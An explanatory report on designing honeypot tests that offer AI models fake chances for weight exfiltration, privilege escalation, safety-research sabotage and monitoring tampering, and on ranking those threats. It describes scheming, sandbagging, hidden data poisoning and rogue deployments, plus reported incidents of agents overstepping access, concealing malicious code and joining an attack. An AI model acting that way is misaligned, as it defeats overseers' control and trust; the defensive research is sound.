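# Choosing which fake opportunities to plant when testing AI systems for misconduct

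## What honeypot tests are and what developers must decide

A honeypot test gives an AI model a staged opportunity for misconduct, called a honeypot or trap, and records whether the model takes it. AI companies and government testing institutes run these tests to find out whether a model would work against its developers if it had the chance, before it has a real one. The trap might be a password that seems to unlock the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or a coding task that would let the model weaken the software that monitors it. A well-behaved model doing its task has no reason to take the opportunity, and a run in which the model takes it is called a hit. Building traps takes money and expert time. The same experts could instead work on audits, in which people review actions the model took in real work, so developers have to decide which traps are worth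 building and how much effort to reserve for audits.

### From computer security to AI agents

The term "honeypot" comes from computer security. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a system, or a resource such as a file on a server, that attracts intruders the way honey attracts bears. Spitzner (2003), in *Honeypots*, defines it by its value to the owner, as a resource "whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use of that resource". Nobody in the organisation has a legitimate reason to connect to it, so almost any connection is a probe or an attack. A conventional alarm system might raise 10,000 alerts in a day, while Spitzner's honeypot raises ten, nearly all of them worth investigating. It can also catch new methods of attack, since the owner does not have to describe the attack in advance. However, a honeypot records only the activity that reaches it, so it misses an intruder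 who attacks only the machine next door.

Suppose an AI company uses a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself, throughout its own software. The agent already has access to the company's systems. Engineers leave a file of fake login details in one of the folders where it works, with a note saying that the login opens the server holding the model's weights. The agent has been asked to fix a faulty date display and doesn't need the login. If it tries the login anyway, it has taken the bait. *Honeypots for AI Agents*, a blog post by a network-security practitioner, recommends this kind of bait on the ground that a decoy with no legitimate use produces almost no false positives. The post takes the idea directly from the decoy servers of the 2000s.

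Not every trap has that near-perfect record. If the company instead asks the agent to speed up the program that scans agents' logs for misconduct, the agent has to open and edit the monitoring code to do its job, so editing it isn't evidence of misconduct. Whether the run counts as a hit depends on what the edit does. The new version might quietly skip one category of log, for instance, but a careless engineer could make the same edit by accident. Somebody has to judge each suspicious run, and some will turn out to be false alarms, runs flagged as misconduct that have an innocent explanation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave four models chances to sabotage safety research and had another model grade the transcripts. When people reviewed a subset of the runs that the grader had flagged as sabotage, every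 run they reviewed was a false alarm.

### Scheming, capability and propensity

Developers most want to use honeypots to detect scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers and users do not endorse. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, published by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues in July 2026, adds that the model does so knowingly, which rules out mistakes. Scheming also differs from overeager action, where a model breaks a limit to finish its assigned task and has no hidden goal. For example, an agent that switches off a security check because the check keeps blocking its tests is overeager. It would be scheming if it switched off the check so that it could later copy itself out of the company, and described the change as a clean-up. The agent could run identical commands in both cases.

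Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, draw three preconditions for scheming from earlier work: the model must pursue goals consistently across contexts, understand how people are monitoring it, and recognise that covert action would serve its goal. Whether a model can do all this (its capability) is a separate question from whether it does so of its own accord (its propensity). Ruan and colleagues separate the two by varying the instructions. They withhold any long-term goal or any hint about strategy to measure propensity, and supply an explicit goal, hints on how to pursue it, or both to measure capability.

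Developers can sometimes stop at the first question. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built five tests of a model's ability to get around oversight and eleven of its ability to reason about itself and its surroundings. They argue that a model which fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming, regardless of its goals, and none of the models they tested reached a worrying level. This argument doesn't require honeypots, but it covers only the models they tested. Once a later model passes, the argument no longer holds and the developer needs evidence about propensity, which honeypots are one of the few ways to get.

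### Three settings for a trap

Spitzner divides computer honeypots into those that emulate a system and those that give the intruder a real one. Emulation takes few resources and contains the intruder, but it records less, and a skilled attacker will eventually notice it. A real system captures behaviour its owner didn't anticipate, but an intruder can use it to attack other machines. Developers of AI traps face a similar trade-off, with a further option in live work.

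In a fully simulated scenario, nothing around the model is real, so its actions can't do real harm. Souly and colleagues built theirs on Petri, an open-source tool in which a second model plays the human users and writes the output of every command the tested model runs. The tested model is supposed to believe that it is a research assistant inside an AI company. The researchers only had to edit a description to change the purpose of the research, the method, whether the work threatened to replace the model, and whether a user was present. Ruan and colleagues went further and had models write the scenarios too, which gave them 400 scenarios drawing on 1,334 software tools across 28 subject areas.

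Simulated scenarios can look fake, and a model that detects the flaws may behave well because it identifies the scenario as a likely test. Researchers call this problem evaluation awareness. Souly and colleagues found that the standard version of Petri could invent suspiciously convenient tools and return obviously fake replies. To make the scenarios more realistic, they reverse-engineered Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, and copied its tools and its pattern of requests. One of the tested models rated the new transcripts less test-like than the old in 74% of comparisons, though the sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real use did. Human raters who reviewed a sample from *SchemeArena* also found the tools less convincing than the rest of the setup they scored, giving the agent's role 3.88 out of 4 for plausibility but the fit of its tools only 2.93.

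Automatic generation also affects how the results should be interpreted. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it during a trial run, and in those trials the model had a long-term goal and a light hint to pursue it. This is a sensible way to collect situations where scheming is possible, but the rate of scheming across the 400 scenarios does not estimate how often a model would scheme in ordinary work.

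A second kind of trap places an invented assignment in a copy of a real codebase, with the files, change history and programming tools that engineers use. *AutoHoney*, a pipeline presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, generates traps of this kind across four production codebases, and Google DeepMind has staged similar tasks in its own alignment research code. Far less in these traps can look fake, so misconduct in them comes closer to showing what the model would do at work. But they require access and labour. An outside tester usually cannot get a company's internal code and has to approximate it, as the UK institute did. Even inside the company, someone must find places in the code where misconduct would be possible and would matter, then check that the task still makes sense.

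The agent in such a copy runs real commands, so the copy has to be sealed. *AI Safety* (2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic disclosed, in which agents took part in cybersecurity exercises run by a third party. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access and did not limit where the agents could search, but a configuration error had left the machines connected to the public internet. The exercises tested hacking skill, but the same error would be more serious in a honeypot that invites a model to copy out its own weights. Designers of real-system honeypots faced this problem long ago, and Spitzner describes a gateway that lets attackers in and restricts what they can send out.

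The remaining option is to place the trap in live work. For example, engineers could leave the bogus login in the folders where the agent does its daily tasks. *Catching AIs red-handed*, a 2024 essay by Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes another method, in which the developer turns some real requests into fake escape opportunities as they come in. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect this to take less work than writing artificial requests from scratch. A live trap can also catch a model that behaves badly only in deployment, because the setting is real and the model handles far more requests there than in testing. However, the developer has much less control. Somebody may be waiting for the result of the altered task, the bait has to be harmless even if the agent uses it in a way nobody planned, and the agent's other permissions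 remain real during the test.

### Why one catch is worth so much

Redwood Research's essay on escape gives the main reason to fund honeypot tests. "Escape" is shorthand for self-exfiltration (a model copying its weights to computers outside the developer's control) and other outcomes that are hard to reverse. Shlegeris and Greenblatt argue that a failed escape attempt can expose the model and spoil its later chances. This puts the model in a similar position to its developer, whose safety measures, as people often observe, need to fail only once.

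Suppose safeguards catch 99% of a model's escape attempts and the other 1% succeed. If nothing changes after a catch, a model that makes 100 attempts escapes with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Now suppose each catch halves the chance that the next attempt succeeds. The chances are then 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to about 2% however long the model keeps trying. Half of that 2% comes from the first attempt. If the developer shuts the model down after the first catch, the model gets only one attempt and the total risk is 1%.

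The halving is an assumption with no experimental support. It also requires the developer to respond, since a catch doesn't lower the model's chances otherwise. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect resistance, because customers may have contracts that penalise the company when the model is unavailable, and many people inside the company will not want to switch it off. Shlegeris and Greenblatt therefore want companies to commit to a response in advance.

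A honeypot can give the developer the benefit of catching an escape attempt without the 1% risk that the attempt succeeds, because there is no server to escape to. With a real attempt, the developer runs that risk even if the safeguards catch it.

A hit in a honeypot test is useful only if it is convincing. Shlegeris and Greenblatt count a model as caught when the developer is extremely confident of having found inputs on which it takes catastrophic actions far more often than it would if it were not looking for chances to do so. In their example, one copy of a coding agent writes a subtle security flaw into important software, a second reviews the code and carefully avoids the tests that would expose the flaw, and a third uses the flaw to try to take control of a computer in the data centre. Nobody could attribute that sequence to clumsiness. A single odd edit in a staged task is much weaker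 evidence, and even a plainly deliberate act might have a motive other than scheming. Misconduct by a similar model may justify a shutdown or inform research, but the developer learns most from testing the model it intends to deploy.

Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that readings of a model's internal workings alone are unlikely to persuade a company to withdraw a model or spend much more on safety, whereas recorded bad behaviour might. Finding no bad behaviour is much weaker evidence than finding some. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence that models aren't scheming* argues that searching for bad behaviour before release is useful but unlikely to yield strong evidence of innocence. Souly and colleagues, who confirmed no sabotage in any of their four models, concede that a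 model with a real tendency to sabotage might act only when highly confident of escaping notice, or might wait for some other trigger.

### The choices that follow

A developer has to start with the threats, since a trap tests only for the kind of misconduct it offers. Each threat pathway, or route by which a model's actions could lead to severe harm, needs its own bait. The case for a first catch is also stronger for some pathways than for others. Shlegeris and Greenblatt deliberately consider only concentrated harm, which takes just a few actions. Diffuse harm takes many small actions, such as slightly worse work on every safety project for a year, and perhaps no single action would look deliberate.

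Developers must also decide which opportunity to stage for each threat, in which of the settings, and how tempting to make it. They can then build more traps or run each one more often. To use invented figures, and ignoring the work of building the traps, 1,000 runs could be split into ten traps run 100 times each or 200 traps run five times each. The ten would probably expose a model that takes one of those opportunities once in fifty tries. The 200 are better at finding a model that always takes a particular opportunity that nobody thought to include among the ten. Developers must also decide which parts of the company's work to place the traps in and whether to run them before or after release. Placement matters even more if the model expects to meet traps.

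The last decision is how much of the budget to spend on audits. According to a calculation in Redwood's essay, if a scheming model makes 1,000 attempts at misconduct over its period of use and cannot tell early use from late, careful review of the first 0.25% of its work has a 92% chance of covering at least one attempt, although the reviewers may still fail to notice it. By the same arithmetic, the chance is about 2.5% if the model makes only ten attempts. Audits on that scale therefore suit a model that misbehaves often. To catch a model that waits for a rare good opportunity, the developer has to review vastly more work or stage the opportunity, which helps only if the model believes it is real.

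## Four kinds of fake opportunity and the harms they stand for

Developers can sort most honeypots by what they offer the model: its own weights, permissions that nobody granted it, a chance to spoil safety research, or a chance to weaken monitoring. The most detailed descriptions of the corresponding harms are in the risk reports of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses a model called Claude Mythos Preview, treats these harms as intermediate outcomes. An escaped model, for example, has not yet hurt anybody, but its escape makes later harm easier. This helps honeypot designers, who can stage an escape attempt but not the catastrophe that might follow months later.

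### Weight exfiltration

In the kind of self-exfiltration Anthropic describes, a model copies its weights to an outside server, sets up the software it needs to run there, and buys or steals more computing power. The copy could then keep working without monitoring or other safeguards. Even if the model never gets the copy running, criminals may be able to steal the weights from a poorly protected server.

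A trap simulates only the theft of the weights. The bait can be the fake login from the earlier example and a network connection that seems to lead outside the company. Opening the file containing the login shouldn't count as a hit, because agents read many files during a task. Trying the login is stronger evidence, and starting to send the weights to an outside address is the clearest hit. Testers should decide which actions count as hits before they see any results.

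Some innocent work looks like exfiltration. Engineers move weights between data centres, and an agent with vague instructions to back up a model might pick an outside server. Anthropic expects that if Mythos Preview ever tried to exfiltrate itself, it would most likely be as an extreme workaround in a long, difficult task, and that the model wouldn't try to hide it. That would be an overeager action, though a very serious one. A task unrelated to weights or outside computers removes most of this ambiguity.

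A believable escape route is hard to build. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a later company report, lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must approve access. A model that knows about such controls has good reason to distrust a stray password, so testers have to imitate both the controls and a plausible gap in them. The test also doesn't show whether the model could keep running after an escape. Anthropic thought that running independently without detection was near or beyond the limits of Mythos Preview's abilities.

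### Privilege escalation

In privilege escalation, an agent gains permissions beyond those it was given. The extra access may do no damage by itself, but it can lead to a rogue internal deployment, in which a model runs on the developer's own computers without the required safeguards. Such a model doesn't have to get its weights past the company's outer defences, but it does have to keep using the company's computing power without anyone noticing.

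The bait can be an administrator's login, or a setting that switches off permission checks, placed next to a task that the agent can finish without either. A hit counts only if the instructions ruled out the extra access, or the system refused it, before the agent went around the restriction. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the agent broke a rule. In the three misconfigured exercises mentioned earlier, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms, but their instructions set no limit on where they could search. Anthropic later found a fourth case of unauthorised access, from January 2026.

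This trap probably has more innocent look-alikes than any of the others. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an agent that an employee had given an open-ended task on a group of company machines with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start several sub-agents, which take on parts of a task, with their permission checks switched off. No monitoring covered them, and one deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Apart from its purpose, the incident was very close to a rogue internal deployment. If a trap lets an agent start sub-agents without permission checks, its instructions must not steer the agent towards doing so.

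Concealment helps to identify scheming but doesn't prove it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs an agent acted against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, the agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to fake approval for it. Yet it may have concealed its actions only to solve the challenge. A designer who wants to separate scheming from overeager action should therefore offer access that is useless for the assigned task. This is probably the easiest of the four traps to stage, since a spare login and a clearly written limit may be enough.

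### Sabotage of safety research

A company that uses a model to test its safeguards may come to trust a safeguard that doesn't work. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 gives the example of a model that subtly misrepresents research results. The errors add up until the company relies on a safeguard that the model later exploits. A model could also cause this harm with a few well-chosen actions, such as planting a damaging bug or tampering with a small number of experiments to reverse the conclusion.

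Traps work well for testing this targeted form. Suppose an agent has to measure how well a new monitor catches misconduct, and it can edit the file that records which examples are actually misconduct. The agent could make a good monitor look useless by changing enough labels. The run counts as a hit if the agent changes the labels without a valid reason and reports the result as genuine. For this pathway, Anthropic likewise focuses on actions that would look clearly wrong to anyone who saw them directly.

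Mistakes are the main source of false alarms. Research agents write faulty code, discard data for defensible reasons and overstate weak findings. Testers can better distinguish mistakes from sabotage by running two versions of the task, one where the honest result would lead to tighter control of the model and one where it wouldn't affect the model. A careless agent should make similar errors in both, whereas a saboteur should make more in the first.

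These traps probably take the most expert time to build. An expert has to know the right answer, find ways to spoil the experiment that a model would also think of, and then judge whether an odd choice was deliberate. Some research work is very hard to test with traps, because an agent that proposes a poor hypothesis or reads a result too pessimistically may leave no altered file behind. Anthropic expects its own monitoring to be less effective in those parts of research too.

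### Tampering with monitoring

Weaker monitoring gives a model more opportunities for every other kind of misconduct. Anthropic describes a model that routinely checks whether important work gives it a chance to disable the systems that monitor it.

The simplest bait is a switch that turns off logging, placed where an agent can reach it during a task that doesn't require it. Almost any use of the switch is suspicious. A coding task inside the monitoring software allows subtler tampering, but it also gives the agent a legitimate reason to edit the code, as in the earlier log scanner example. Testers can run the old and new versions on the same logs, including some with known misconduct, and see what the new version misses. This shows the loss of coverage but not whether the agent intended it. If the agent notes the loss in its reasoning but omits it from its summary, that is much stronger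 evidence of intent.

Companies also create similar gaps by accident. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, people hired by outside vendors to give feedback on Claude used it from May 2025 to April 2026 without the filters that block dangerous requests about biology. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped Anthropic from recording what the filters would have flagged, and this affected about 133 million exchanges. The report doesn't suggest that a model was responsible. An agent that proposed the same setting in a trap would look like a saboteur, but it might have made an ordinary configuration error.

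A developer can stage this trap fairly easily inside the company because the monitoring code already exists, but keeping the details of the monitoring secret is harder. Anthropic left the specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public version of its August report, partly to keep them out of future training data. A trap built on the real code lets the model see how the monitoring works, so the developer also has to keep the transcripts out of training.

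### Anthropic's lists of threat pathways

Anthropic has published several lists of threat pathways. The first appeared in October 2025 in the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025; Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which was practice for reports that company policy might later require. One of the nine pathways listed was leaking confidential information to sabotage the developer. Anthropic said this was the pathway it was least able to rule out, but also the one furthest removed from direct catastrophe.

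Two reports from February 2026, the one on Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (2026), leave out leaks and list the other eight pathways. The April update on Mythos Preview lists only six, because Anthropic also dropped the two that concern other AI developers and governments. It had released the model to only a small group of outside customers, and it judged that this reduced the risk from outside use enough to omit them.

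The August 2026 report returned to eight pathways to harm. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reproduces the list, which combines the six from April with the two that Anthropic had removed. A likely reason is the general release of Claude Fable 5 in June, which Anthropic said in the accompanying document had opened new pathways to harm. The number of pathways therefore depends more on where Anthropic's models are in use than on any change in what a scheming model might attempt.

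The table matches all nine pathways to the four traps. The matches are judgements based on the mechanisms that Anthropic describes.

| Pathway | Anthropic's lists | Closest trap | What the trap leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse underperformance on safety research | All | None | The harm appears only across many tasks |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | All | Sabotage of safety research | Bad hypotheses and slanted interpretation |
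| Code backdoors for future models | All | Tampering with monitoring, or a task in other security code | Whether a later model could find and use the flaw |
| Poisoning the training data of future models | All | None; a task in a data pipeline covers part of it | Whether the data would change the next model |
| Leaks that sabotage the developer | October 2025 only | Exfiltration, with documents in place of weights | What the leak would lead to |
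| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | All | Weight exfiltration; privilege escalation for the first step | Survival outside the company |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | All | Privilege escalation, followed by tampering with monitoring | Staying hidden for weeks |
| Undermining research at other AI developers | All except April 2026 | Sabotage of safety research, in a simulated company | The other company's real systems |
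| Undermining decisions in major governments | All except April 2026 | None | Advice whose effects appear much later |

Setting traps for every row would still leave some threats uncovered. Anthropic regards its pathways as representative enough that a strong case against each would give fairly high assurance overall. thezvi agrees that the list is useful and necessary, but not that it is sufficient. A company's success with eight dangers it prepared for is little evidence that it can handle one it didn't think of. The same objection applies to traps, since designers usually start from the same list.

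Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* warns that a model might acquire bad goals during use and pass them to other copies, for instance through a shared memory. Company reports mostly neglect this danger, with the Mythos Preview update as an exception. Testers could give an agent the chance to leave instructions for other agents in a shared memory. But agents leave each other notes in normal work, so only the content of a note could show misconduct.

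### Harms without a short trap

Diffuse underperformance is the clearest gap in the table. A model that sandbags, or deliberately performs poorly, might write slow code, follow unpromising ideas and misdiagnose small bugs. Each act is easy and looks like an innocent error. Anthropic notes that the model would have to do this very often to have much effect, while keeping its error rate close to what people expect from its other work. A staged task can capture one bad answer, but it can't show a pattern of small failures spread across the model's work.

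One substitute is to compare performance across many tasks. Anthropic observes that its models have improved on safety-related tests in much the same way as on tests of general ability, which is some evidence against selective sandbagging. But small differences take many tasks to detect. Suppose a model fails 10% of ordinary research tasks and 13% of equally difficult safety tasks. A standard statistical test with a 5% risk of a false positive would need about 1,800 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison would also miss a model that sandbagged equally on both kinds of task.

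The pilot report uses another kind of substitute, in which testers tell the model to misbehave and see whether it can avoid detection. In one test, Anthropic instructed Opus 4 to do worse on machine-learning research without a weaker model noticing. Its sabotage was often obvious enough for the weaker model to catch, and otherwise its work was generally adequate. In SHADE-Arena, a test that combines a harmless main task with a harmful side task, Opus 4 could not keep the side task out of its written reasoning when it used extended thinking. These tests measure capability and don't show whether a model would sandbag without being told to. Anthropic also doubted that it had drawn out Opus 4's full ability. By April 2026, it judged Mythos Preview more reliable than earlier models at keeping such side tasks out of its reasoning.

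Anthropic also argues that serious sandbagging would be hard to miss, because researchers pay close attention to the quality of Claude's work. On projects that are a main priority for at least one employee, it expects selective sandbagging to at most quadruple the time needed to implement a particular experiment or safeguard correctly. The argument depends on people continuing to check the work, and Anthropic expects it to weaken as models become more reliable. thezvi suggests that a model may instead underperform because it lacks motivation. It would then have no plan for a monitor to find.

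Poisoning training data also takes more than one short task. A model that writes training data has to add enough harmful examples to give its successor a lasting bad goal. Each example must be subtle, and the total amount of suspicious material must stay small enough to avoid an investigation. Anthropic says that a model can't produce enough examples in a single transcript.

A trap can test part of this. The agent might work on a program that generates training examples and have an easy way to add some after the safety filters have run. If it adds examples that teach a hidden response to a particular phrase, testers can reasonably count that as a hit. To learn whether the poison works, they would have to train another model on the data. Models trained on another model's output also often pick up its traits unintentionally. Anthropic excludes such unintended transfer from the pathway, so bad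 traits in the successor would not be enough to show deliberate poisoning. The partial substitutes for testing are automatic filters, which cover much but not all of Anthropic's training data, and regular spot checks by people.

### One trap for several pathways

An agent with an administrator's permissions may be able to read the weights, start new computing jobs and change what the company logs. An escalation trap therefore covers the first step of several pathways to harm. Testers can end the run as soon as the agent uses the forbidden login, which keeps the test short but gives little evidence of why the agent wanted the access.

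Testers can also let the agent continue in a sealed copy of the company's systems. If it sends the weights to an outside address, it has attempted exfiltration. If it starts a copy of itself where the monitoring doesn't reach, it has attempted a rogue internal deployment. It might also use the login to finish its task and then stop, which suggests overeager action. The longer run takes more work to set up, because the weights, the job system and the log settings all have to look real.

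If an agent refuses the login, the test gives no information about the later steps. The agent might respect a clear prohibition and still misuse access that the company had already given it. This matters in practice because Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview already had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in the six pathways it assessed. Some traps should therefore start with the access already in place and test only whether the agent misuses it. These traps would be especially useful for rogue internal deployment, the only pathway for which Anthropic rated the model's apparent lack of inclination as weak reassurance.

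## Ranking threats by harm and likelihood

A developer who can't afford a trap for every pathway has to decide which threats matter most. One way is to estimate three things for each threat: its severity (how much harm it would do), the chance that the model attempts it, and the chance that an attempt succeeds. Multiplying them gives the expected harm:

expected harm = severity × P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

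The last term is the probability of success given that the model tries.

The ranking can change if an estimate is wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose weight theft would do 100 units of harm, the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting it during its period of use, and one attempt in ten succeeds. The expected harm is 100 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.01. Breaking into a restricted system to finish a task might do only 1 unit of harm, but with a 1 in 10 chance of an attempt and a 1 in 2 chance of success, its expected harm is 1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so it ranks higher. But if the developer has underestimated the chance of attempted weight theft by a factor of ten, the expected harm from theft is 0.1, and theft ranks above the break-in.

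Honeypots provide evidence about how likely a model is to attempt misconduct. For the worst threats, this is usually harder to estimate than the chance that an attempt succeeds or the severity of the harm. Developers can estimate the chance of success in other ways, for example by telling a model to attack the safeguards and counting how often it gets through. Estimates of severity rest mostly on argument, because nobody has observed the worst outcomes.

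The probability that a model tries something and the probability that it succeeds also affect each other. A scheming model would wait for good odds, so the developer should estimate its chance of success at the moments it would choose, which may be much higher than at an average moment. Better security should make such a model less likely to try. But an overeager agent tries when something blocks its task, so tighter restrictions may give it more to work around.

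### Anthropic's separate estimates of attempt and success

Anthropic's April 2026 update on Mythos Preview splits the question the same way. One assessment estimates the risk that the model attempts a harmful action, using evidence such as an alignment audit, trial use inside the company and monitoring of the training data. A second assessment covers monitoring and security, and estimates the risk that an attempt succeeds. Tests of the model's ability to act covertly count towards both.

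On the first question, Anthropic had moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the six pathways. It was less confident than it had been about earlier models, partly because the new model was more capable and partly because it sometimes ignored instructions to get around technical obstacles. In fewer than 0.0002% of its responses, the model was also dishonest about such actions or tried to make them harder to notice. A heavily used model produces many responses, though, and a rate of 0.0002% would mean 20 such cases in ten million.

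Anthropic found no sign of a hidden goal in Mythos Preview and considered three possible explanations: the model had no such goal, it had concealed one, or the tests had not triggered the relevant behaviour. Anthropic judged the first significantly more likely, partly because it doubted that the model could reliably keep a secret across so many kinds of test.

The update then rates how much each consideration reassures Anthropic about each pathway. The table groups those ratings by the part of the calculation they affect.

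| Pathway | Model unlikely to attempt it | Safeguards likely to stop or catch it | Other reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse underperformance on safety research | Moderate | Weak | Moderate: people still check the work; weak: training on similar tasks discourages it |
| Targeted undermining of safety research | Moderate | Moderate | Weak: people still check the work |
| Code backdoors for future models | Moderate | Moderate | None listed |
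| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Weak | Weak: later safeguards should be stronger |
| Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation | Moderate | Weak | Moderate: limited stakes |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Weak | Weak | Moderate: no sign that the model would use the deployment for harm |

A developer can compare the rows but can't multiply the ratings, because they aren't probabilities. Rogue internal deployment has the weakest support on both attempt and success. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might launch a rogue deployment just to get around a permission or usage limit, and that even one success could have serious consequences. It was less worried about targeted sabotage of research, because catching even a small share of attempts would probably let staff search for similar cases and reverse most of the damage.

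Severity matters less in the update. Anthropic selected threats that could cause a very large increase in the likelihood of later disaster, such as a rise of at least 50% in the risk of a global catastrophe. Beyond that, it doesn't score the pathways on harm, and it treats limited stakes as reassuring only for self-exfiltration.

### Greenblatt's ranking

Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 ranking, in Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, gives severity much more weight. He was setting priorities for safeguards in general rather than traps specifically. He ranks rogue internal deployment first, sabotage of work that the developer depends on second, and other security failures, including self-exfiltration, third.

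Rogue internal deployment ranks first mainly because of computing power. A model running unmonitored in the developer's data centre can use the computers there, whereas an escaped model has to find its own. Greenblatt imagines a rogue model that secretly takes a large fraction of the machines, such as 25%, and can tamper with any program running on them. It could do its own AI research, plan how to gain power, and corrupt the developer's safety experiments and safeguards. He considers this nearly as bad as a failure can be.

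Greenblatt is much less sure that it could happen, because staff would normally notice if a quarter of the machines were doing unexplained work. He finds the scenario most plausible once AI systems carry out most AI research and people have lost track of the details, and he wants security experts to study whether it is feasible. Smaller deployments are much easier. In Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, Shlegeris estimates that a model with access to its own weights might start an unmonitored copy with about twenty lines of simple code. Even with only ten processors for one hour, the copy could take thousands of unrestricted actions to look for a more lasting foothold.

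Sabotage ranks second because it damages the work meant to reduce every other risk. Greenblatt expects developers to use AI systems they don't fully trust for safety research, and eventually to hand the work over to systems they have good reason to trust, a handover that sabotage could cause to fail. Among the kinds of work AI could sabotage, he ranks easily checked safety research first, then other software work such as security improvements, and then tasks such as defence against biological attacks. He ranks work that is very hard to check, such as strategic advice, sixth of seven overall, because it is difficult to obtain and his plan doesn't depend on it. This order suits trap designers because the highest-ranked research is also the easiest for an expert to judge.

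Greenblatt puts self-exfiltration third because an escaped model would probably have much less computing power and no special access to the company. Other organisations with similar models would therefore outpace it. If anyone can already download the weights, or several groups have stolen them, one more copy adds less danger. Manipulation of people comes fourth and deliberate failure on capability tests fifth. Overt large-scale harm such as terrorism comes last because even basic monitoring should catch it.

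Rogue internal deployment stands out in both Anthropic's ratings and Greenblatt's list, for different reasons. Greenblatt emphasises how much damage it could do, while Anthropic has little reassurance that a model wouldn't try it or that safeguards would stop it. Both are good reasons to build a fake opportunity for rogue internal deployment first.

### Willingness to pause

Greenblatt's ranking assumes a developer that is willing and able to pause for about six months to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. If the developer were less willing to pause, he would rank sabotage above rogue internal deployment, because preventing rogue deployments might then be infeasible. If a pause of more than five years seemed likely, he might move self-exfiltration above sabotage. An escape would do more harm to a developer planning a long pause, because the developer couldn't stop the escaped copy's work,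 which could make the pause unworkable.

The adjustment for low willingness may not apply to traps, because it reflects the cost of preventing rogue deployments, and a trap tests only whether the model would attempt one. A developer that can't afford prevention can probably still afford the test. If the model falls for the trap, the developer might use that result to argue for spending more on prevention.

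### The case for ranking exfiltration higher

The best argument for ranking self-exfiltration higher is that it may be irreversible. Shlegeris thinks rogue internal deployments might be much harder to prevent than exfiltration, because a company can limit how much data leaves its data centre. But the company knows where its data centre is and can shut the whole thing down, at great expense, which it can't do once a copy is running elsewhere.

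Some safeguards are also less useful against irreversible harm. Anthropic accepts that much of its monitoring is unsuitable for such harm because it reviews a model's actions after they happen. Anthropic also disagrees somewhat with Shlegeris about prevention. It limits outgoing data and thinks any single attempt to steal the weights is somewhat unlikely to succeed, but it considers these protections only weak reassurance. A developer whose weights are less secure than Shlegeris assumes should rank exfiltration higher than he would.

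Greenblatt says an escape would be far more dangerous if attack were much easier than defence, or if the model allied with a government that has plenty of computing power but couldn't steal the model on its own.

Anthropic makes the opposite case for Mythos Preview. It considers the potential for major harm after an escape low compared with most of the other pathways, and says the benefit of catching the model in the act arguably outweighs the damage if it succeeds. That judgment depends on the model's limited ability to survive and do harm outside the company, so the developer has to repeat the estimate for each more capable model. Exfiltration and rogue internal deployment also overlap. Anthropic lists weight theft among the fast attacks that a rogue internal deployment might complete before anyone caught it, so a trap for rogue deployment also covers one route to exfiltration.

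### Concentrated and diffuse harm

Some serious threats are hard to stage, so testers can't choose which traps to build by expected harm alone. In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt places threats on a spectrum from concentrated to diffuse. He puts breaches of a company's basic security rules, which take just a few actions, at the concentrated end and most other threats towards the diffuse end.

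Traps suit concentrated harm better than diffuse sabotage because one staged task can contain the whole harmful act. If an agent starts an unmonitored copy of itself, testers see everything they need in a single run, and the act breaks a rule they can state in advance. Diffuse sabotage is a pattern of small failures, which a single run can't show.

Shlegeris argues that launching a rogue internal deployment is simple, but that causing a catastrophe with it would take either many actions or a few wildly superhuman ones. The launch is therefore the part to test. By the time the model takes the later actions, the normal safeguards no longer apply and the developer has lost most of its chances to catch those actions.

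Sabotage is mostly diffuse, but in rare cases a few bad actions could ruin one critical piece of work. Greenblatt thinks developers should be able to identify these cases and review them closely. They are also the best places for sabotage traps. A reader commenting on his essay adds that concentrated harm isn't always urgent. A single batch of poisoned data could misalign the next model, but the developer would have plenty of time to find it before training began, so a trap there is less pressing than one for an action that causes immediate damage.

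### What agents did in the 2026 incidents

The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence on how often models attempt these things. In the largest, in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability, and had meant to isolate them from one another. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated the incident with a member of Redwood Research's staff. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

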